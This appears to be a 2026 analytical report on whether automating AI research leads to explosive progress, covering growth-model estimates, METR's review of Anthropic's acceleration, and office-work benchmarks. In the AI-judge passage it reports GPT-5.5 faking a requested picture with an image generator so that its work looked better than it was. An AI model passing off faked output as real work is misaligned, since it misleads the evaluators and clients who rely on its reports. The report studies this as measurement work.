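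The main question is whether small experiments can replace large ones. If methods that work in a model a thousandth of the usual size reliably work at full size, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the computing power needed for one full-sized test. Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs in some cases, such as predicting how much a model will improve with more computing power. But if their ability to extrapolate stays the same, the laboratory gains only a fixed number of extra tests. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. A more efficient algorithm alone doesn't help, because it reduces the computing power needed for the small test and the full-sized run by the same proportion.

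Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to improve in this way. That is plausible, but Whitfill and Wu have no data on it. They assume that AI contributed nothing to research before 2025.

### More capable or cheaper to run

Most estimates of r assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress can accelerate while people still do some of the work. In that case, AI has to become able to do more of the tasks and also become cheaper to run.

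AI can speed up research by learning to do more tasks or by running on fewer chips, but neither improvement can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose a laboratory has a thousand human researchers and enough chips to run AI equivalent to another thousand. If the AI learns to do almost every research task but needs as many chips as before, the total workforce is still only two thousand. If it needs only a thousandth as many chips but still can't do 10% of the tasks, the people doing those tasks eventually limit the pace of the rest.

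Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for efficiency, the figure in the table of estimates, and at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) for capability. The capability estimate is based on METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks METR uses, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. Tadepalli counts less than half of the growth in horizons, because the rest came from more computing power.

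The capability figure is probably too high, because the research people will still be doing at the end is likely to be much harder to specify and score than METR's tasks. AI might double its time horizon on METR's tasks and still be unable to do 60 per cent of that remaining research.

When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the simulations produced an explosion. That figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges come from scattered and sometimes contradictory studies. The simulations are more useful for suggesting that researchers ought to measure efficiency growth. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

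Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It also leaves out most of the benefit of AI with better research taste than any person, which makes an explosion look harder. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on both factors, so the 49 per cent figure doesn't test it.

### Help from chips and the wider economy

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, separates three feedback loops in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* Based on judgement rather than data, it gives about a 50 per cent chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating, about 65 per cent for better chip technology alone, and about 80 per cent for AI that helps to produce more chips. The loops it considers more likely to sustain an acceleration are also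 slower.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyze mathematically how such loops combine. In their model, research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They prove that growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these effects exceeds the diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. Software progress with an r of 0.9 would slow down on its own, but better chips and larger research budgets might keep it accelerating.

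In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output still goes to infinity within six years. Tasks that AI can't do don't change this result if automation spreads quickly enough. The proof shows that an r slightly below 1 for software would not rule out an explosion. The six-year figure is much less certain, because it depends on the values chosen for the simulation. Six years is also too long for the fast takeoff in *AI 2027*, which has to happen before anyone can build many new chip factories.

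### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, any r above 1 eventually makes S infinite. With a β of 0.5, an α of 0.6 and a first doubling of six months, this takes about seven and a half years. No one expects this in reality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the infinity comes from treating self-improvement as continuous, when it happens in rounds. AI finds an improvement, the laboratory trains a new model with it, and only then can the new model look for the next one.

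Ord proves that capability reaches infinity by a finite date only if the improvements add up to an unlimited total and the rounds add up to a limited time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the second condition, because together they never take more than two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also keep getting shorter, but they fail it because their total length grows without limit. If every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, capability can't reach infinity by a finite date, however large each improvement is.

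The time it takes to train a model matters well before progress would become infinite. Chan and colleagues calculate that efficiency would double about every two weeks once progress is ten times as fast as today. Large training runs now take three months or more, and a three-month run would have to make AI about a hundred times as efficient to keep up. A laboratory could shorten its runs as training becomes more efficient, or keep improving one model after its main training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

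Ord thinks the likely result is a limited burst. Growth accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a steady rate that may be far above today's, then tapers off as the software approaches its limits. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle eventually limits the acceleration, and that rising difficulty can end it. In its model of several competing laboratories, progress across the industry can accelerate if they learn from each other's improvements, even when no laboratory's progress could accelerate alone. An estimate of r for a single company could therefore be too low for the industry.

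Ord also shows that we can't tell from past returns whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on how returns behave at levels nobody has seen. This matters less for a forecast of the next few years. A fast takeoff requires a few years of progress in a few months, and the estimates of r help forecast one if they hold for even ten doublings.

### Whether the acceleration has started

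*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tests the condition against current AI by estimating how much more productive AI research becomes each time models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If the increase is at least 15 per cent, progress can accelerate without any more people or chips. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9 per cent. Models gain about 15 points a year, so after a year research would be about 3.6 times as productive at 9 per cent a point, compared with about eight times at 15 per cent.

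By this estimate, AI is speeding up research, but the speedup can't yet sustain itself. The 9 per cent figure is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it may be too high. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out reaching the threshold soon. They published it in September 2026, two months before METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic.

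They add that an acceleration might be confined mostly to the skills that improve AI. The equation would then correctly predict an explosion in software efficiency, but the effect on office work could still be modest.

### The experiment that would settle it

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly. In the most informative version, a leading laboratory would give every team the same experiment compute, but give some teams ten times as many automated researchers as usual and others a hundred times as many. It would then test each team's best methods in much larger training runs.

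With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, the teams with a hundred times the labour would produce about three times as much as those with ten times. At an elasticity of 0.5, they would produce only 9 per cent more. The trial needs the large runs at the end because the disagreement is about whether results from small experiments hold at full size. Those runs make the trial expensive, but a laboratory could save money by testing the methods at several intermediate sizes and checking whether the gains shrink.

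Such a trial could take months, and it would not measure β, which is how quickly ideas get harder to find, because that takes several doublings of efficiency to see. Economists need records that only the companies have to estimate it. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory.

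## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

In autumn 2026, METR saw some of the internal records that economists want from the companies. Evidence from other sources only partly supports its findings about Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

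The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't include uncertainty about METR's method. When METR analysed the scores in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. If the first explanation is right, the true figure is probably nearer 1.4 than 1.9.

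The period METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The best models now get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so the scores are becoming a poorer guide to further progress.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also rules out the argument, which someone could make from public models alone, that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was the same before and after it. The result surprised many specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

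METR is much less sure what caused the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and its figure of about 80 per cent for AI's share applies only to the current acceleration. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, AI has presumably contributed mostly by helping people get more done.

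### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. The table lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

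Outsiders would need this material to judge the 80 per cent figure. Estimates of algorithmic progress, for instance, would show how much of the rise in benchmark scores came from better research. Even the full evidence would not settle the matter, because much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR reports that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine the evidence.

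Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did this midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions, which matters when reading any assessment of this kind.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates how much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

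Cotra notes that researchers improve only algorithms, one of the two parts of effective compute. If the other part, training compute, grows no faster than before, the whole speedup must come from algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast as before for overall progress to double, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. If they normally supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

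Cotra next assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally to research, so that output is proportional to the square root of their product (a Cobb-Douglas form). If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in output, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

The result depends heavily on this assumption. If labour were a poorer substitute for experiments, with an elasticity of 0.7, tripling research output would take about 26 times the labour, and at an elasticity of 0.5 no amount of labour would be enough.

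Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. At the old pace, the company hired people and bought chips just fast enough to offset this. If it improves its algorithms three times as fast, it faces a year's worth of extra difficulty after four months, with only four months' growth in staff and chips. AI has to make up the difference, which grows for as long as the faster pace lasts. Cotra thinks the uplift needed after several months at this pace may be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

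Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in each other's way. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is close to her figure. But people's estimates of their own productivity have been badly wrong before.

Other estimates of how labour converts into progress vary widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast to double overall progress, and he puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about 8. Anthropic's own estimate implied about 40, which he thinks is far too high. Which estimate is right also matters for the 80 per cent figure. If researchers had to work 40 times as fast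 to double progress, AI could hardly be the main cause of the acceleration, because even Anthropic's staff report much smaller gains.

The result also depends on how large the acceleration is. The table applies the first two of Cotra's steps to several values, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes that AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration and that algorithms normally supply half of progress.

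| Total acceleration | Speedup due to AI | Speedup in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low figure METR finds plausible) | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 3 (high figure METR finds plausible) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

A small error in the benchmark estimate produces a large error in the estimated uplift. METR's data are compatible with AI making researchers twice as fast or 18 times as fast, and these speedups imply very different distances from full automation.

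### More chips for experiments

Cotra assumes that experiment compute followed its previous trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it almost certainly didn't. When researchers can suddenly test many more ideas, a lack of chips holds them up, so each extra chip becomes more valuable to the company. Anthropic would then have had a strong reason to give its researchers more chips.

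Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies researchers' productivity by K, and the company responds by multiplying experiment compute by K too, progress speeds up by a factor of K. Labour accounts for 55 per cent of that gain and compute for 45 per cent. Dividing METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to extra compute.

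On METR's main estimate, this would mean that AI by itself speeds up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.7. It would also lower the labour uplift. For algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, researchers have to work about 5 times as fast if experiment compute stays on trend, but only 2.4 times as fast if compute rises with their productivity.

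We can't tell this from METR's finding about training compute, because a company can train its models on the usual schedule while spending far more on experiments. Anthropic's total spending isn't enough to tell us either. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Steady fourfold growth would explain only steady progress. To explain an acceleration, experiments would have to have taken a growing share of the total, or the total would have to have grown faster in the past year than before, and only Anthropic knows whether either happened.

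Tadepalli concedes that his calculation assumes a constant price for extra computing power, which is probably false. A company that wants more chips for research must buy them in a tight market or divert them from customers and training runs. The faster the cost rises, the less computing power the company will add and the more of the credit AI keeps. For AI to keep 80 per cent of the credit, though, the cost of additional computing power would have to rise about two and a half times with every doubling of that power.

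METR's figure could also be right if Anthropic was slow to reallocate its compute. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because allocating compute is among the most important decisions a laboratory makes, and Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. A third possible explanation is that labour matters far more than compute, with weights of perhaps 90 and 10. But laboratories spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests that they don't believe this.

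AI could still fairly be called the cause of the past year's progress if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers so productive. But that reasoning is a poor basis for forecasting a software intelligence explosion, when there would be no extra chips to buy.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

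Kwa (2026) asks how much faster researchers must be working to produce that much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, the simplest model gives a speedup of √8, or about 2.8 times.

The estimated uplift hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would have little use for extra code, so their writing eight times as much implies that AI lets them code 23 times as fast. They would then spend only 17 per cent of their time coding, and the uplift would be 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, they code less than five times as fast but spend 83 per cent of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.9. Allowing for AI being less useful on the most important code lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

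The code may be worth less than it used to be. In an early METR trial, ten programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If AI inflates Anthropic's line count by the same factor, the uplift drops to around 2. Kwa also describes METR staff generating elaborate tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and programmers may write more code because it has become more fun. His central estimate of the uplift is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with the analysis.

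Kwa's uplift of 2.5 to 2.8 is much lower than Cotra's 10. Part of the difference is timing, since Kwa's figure is for the spring and code output was rising fast, from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. But in Kwa's simplest model, an uplift of 10 from coding alone would require a hundred times as much code. For Cotra's figure to be right, AI would also have to help a great deal with the rest of a researcher's job.

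There is some evidence that Claude's research judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how things turned out, judged whose suggestion was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and in April Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. This shows improvement between models, provided that Claude judged the suggestions fairly. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when they had made a mistake.

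In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed more systematic measures of how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

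### Trials with programmers

The main reason to distrust such surveys is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The trial is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, where people use far better models and have much more practice with them. METR tried to update the trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. This time the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new group took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

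METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged programmers too. Those who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

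METR's newest design avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), each participant had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

This is better evidence than a survey, and the gain is large for one change of model. But making a script run faster is the kind of task AI is already best at. In a similar test that Anthropic gives its models, Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. AI could be speeding up such tasks much more than it speeds up research as a whole.

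### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has a formal reason to track how much AI speeds up research. Cotra explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if automated research is plausibly the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

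In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the acceleration might plausibly have passed 2 already. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

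In early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment that week, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic agreed in an amended securities filing that it had, but said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

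The policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But Anthropic did not say that AI had already doubled the company's pace, so its statement doesn't confirm METR's estimate.

### Other laboratories

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speedup in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and a larger organisational effort.

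A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, 29 November). The two statements may be compatible. If research is getting harder, AI could be doing much of the work just to keep progress on trend. The situation could also have changed between October and November. But Kavukcuoglu gave a general impression, whereas the October report was based on measurements, so the report deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes new measurements.

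As at Anthropic, AI writes most of the company's code. If one of the two companies has doubled its pace and the other's pace has not changed, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

OpenAI falls somewhere in between. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot over that period, so, as with Anthropic's acceleration, it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the AI agents produced. OpenAI believes the agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to rise by less than these figures, and it has not published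 an estimate of the speedup.

There is good evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores on well-specified tasks have been rising faster since October 2025, probably 1.4 to 2 times as fast as before. METR's informed guess is that AI caused most of this speedup, but Tadepalli's objection will stand until someone outside the company can see how much computing power went into experiments. Nobody has shown a similar acceleration across the field, and the only other leading laboratory to publish a comparable measurement found none. Forecasts that assume the whole industry is moving at Anthropic's pace therefore go beyond the current evidence.

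## From automated research to automated office work

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could replace every researcher at Anthropic and still be bad at other office work, such as selling insurance. Forecasts of automated office work in the late 2020s therefore also require AI to advance from doing all AI research to being Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and employers to then put it to work. The AI Futures Project expects the advance from SAR to TED-AI to be quick. In November 2026 it forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, replacing the later dates it had given in August.

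### Better researchers and more copies

Once AI can do all AI research, a laboratory can use it to improve whatever its models still do badly. People now do this slowly. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that Mechanize, a start-up that builds training exercises for AI laboratories, describes an engineer spending a week on an exercise to correct one observed failure in a leading model. A hundred thousand automated engineers could write a hundred thousand such exercises in the same week. They might also find a more general solution, as Kokotajlo expects, such as a model that learns an unfamiliar job from a few examples, the way a new employee does.

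*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a forum post, adds that laboratories have so far concentrated on automating AI research. If so, progress on other work may be slow partly for lack of effort, and could speed up when laboratories turn to it. But they have already put some effort into office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company gave this model targeted training for professional settings.

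After one model has learned a job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates how many copies OpenAI could run in late 2025. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations to produce each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At that rate, OpenAI could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on ChatGPT's message counts, was about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

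The harder part is deciding how many tokens make up a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which would give only 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only what GPT-5 could do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain would have given about 100,000 workers.

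Epoch AI's estimate assumed that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100 equivalents for all purposes. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If the stock quadrupled again in 2026, the same method would give about 43 million workers. For comparison, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home, which is nearly 60 million jobs.

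OpenAI's chips might therefore cover much of America's remote work, if the company took them away from its present customers. But if a TED-AI needed ten times as much computation as GPT-5 for a day's work, the same chips would run only about 4 million AI workers. That would be enough to transform a few professions but not to replace most office workers.

### Learning a job without doing it

Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. He argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that they can't practise most jobs inside a data centre. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. An isolated AI could spend a year raising its scores on sales tests without getting better at selling.

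The internet contains a lot of writing about work but few records of people doing it. Code is an exception because the text is itself the product of the work. Reed compares today's training for most other jobs to teaching AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, from chess commentary instead of games. With more efficient learning, a laboratory would need fewer examples, but it would still need some.

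Reed also doubts that laboratories can simulate the missing practice. Even in software, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on the coding test SWE-bench. In business, some of the information doesn't exist yet, because nobody knows which of two products customers will prefer until they can buy both. He doesn't think automated researchers could avoid the problem by inventing an AI that learns on the job, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test which learning method is best.

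This last argument is the weakest. A laboratory could withhold a programming language, several games and a branch of mathematics from a model's training, then measure how quickly the model learns them. It would have plenty of varied problems for comparing learning methods, but it couldn't find out whether the best method for learning a game is also the best for learning to manage a sales team.

AI laboratories are also connected to the wider economy through their products. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day by late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and businesses already use AI agents. Epoch AI points out that millions of copies could learn from their work and share what they learned. If 7 million copies each did one day's work, together they would gain about 30,000 working years of experience. That would teach them little about decisions whose results take years to appear, such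 as which junior employee to promote. But for some of these decisions, records of past results already exist, such as a bank's records of which borrowers repaid.

Such records belong to the bank, and Reed thinks organisations that hold them have more bargaining power than they realise. A laboratory might have to pay for access, or start its own firms to get the data. His objection is therefore strongest against scenarios like *AI 2027*, in which a company builds superintelligence largely in secret. It is weaker against a forecast in which ordinary businesses use each new model and the laboratories learn from the results. In that case, the automation of office work could still follow that of AI research within a few years, though the public would have warning.

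### Freelance projects and office tasks

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures how often AI can complete a freelance project that a client would accept. Its 240 projects come from experienced workers on the freelance site Upwork and include architectural plans, animated advertisements, music and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, although the average cost was $633. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

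In October 2025 the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By then the spending limit per project had risen from $30 to $150 for Fable 5, the agents could use more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work before submission. Some of the gain must have come from these changes to the test, though an employer could make them too.

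By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 21.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which are both only about two months older.

AI can be worth paying for even if its success rate is well below 100 per cent. Suppose an AI attempt costs $100 and the client hires a professional whenever it fails. Trying the AI first saves money on average if it succeeds more than 16 per cent of the time on a $633 project, or more than half the time on a $200 project. The cost of checking the work raises both thresholds, but as success rates rise, employers could start using AI for many kinds of project at about the same time.

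The 41.3 per cent score doesn't mean that AI can do two-fifths of office work, because the RLI leaves out work that requires talking to clients, such as customer service and tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to judge. Reed's objection is strongest for these jobs, so a high score does little to answer it. Many of the projects are in design and media, which most office workers don't do. A TED-AI would also have to handle the awkward parts of nearly every remote job.

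The Center for AI Safety also tried to save money by replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until its scores for older models matched the human ones, then used it on two newer models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent from the human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator instead of making it from its crude 3D model. A judge could only notice this by opening the 3D model in the right software.

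This is close to what Reed fears. A laboratory that relied on the AI judge would have believed that its models were two to three times as good at freelance work as they were. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. A laboratory that only needs to know which of two models is better could keep making progress with such a judge, at least until its models learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

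OpenAI's own test of office work, GDPval, gives much higher scores. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) uses typical tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. In 2025, experts rated the best models' work at least as good as a professional's on about half of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

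One model matched professionals on 85 per cent of GDPval tasks but satisfied the RLI's evaluators on only 6 per cent of projects. GDPval's tasks are well specified, and most of them involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which language models are good at. The RLI's projects often require several kinds of file that must be consistent with each other, made in software that AI still uses poorly. Forecasters could reach opposite conclusions about how close office automation is, depending on which test they use.

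OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch material for GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. The research firm Artificial Analysis still runs 220 GDPval tasks, but it compares models with one another, not with people. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1*, models from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Kimi are too close at the top to separate. This ranking shows little about how many of the tasks still need a person.

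Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* is a harder test that is closer to messy office work. It sets 91 tasks within four projects, each lasting several simulated weeks. The AI has to find what it needs among thousands of emails, meeting transcripts and data files. When the test came out, Fable 5 did best but met every requirement on just 3 per cent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

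| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts rate the work at least as good as a professional's | 84.9% of tasks (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as a professional's | 41.3% of projects (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase, single requirements | The work meets the requirement | 66.1% of requirements (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
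| AA-Briefcase, whole tasks | The work meets every requirement | 3% of tasks (Claude Fable 5, at the test's launch) |

Someone who receives a report that misses a third of its requirements has to find the faults before using it, which can take as long as writing the report. The models also do each AA-Briefcase task without access to their own earlier work on the project, which an employee would have.

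Progress is uneven between tests as well. Fable 5.2 scores almost twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the RLI but about the same on AA-Briefcase's combined score. This supports Reed's view that models acquire skills piecemeal. The RLI results also make it harder to forecast office work from time horizons, because AI was no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models took minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

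### What has happened to output and jobs

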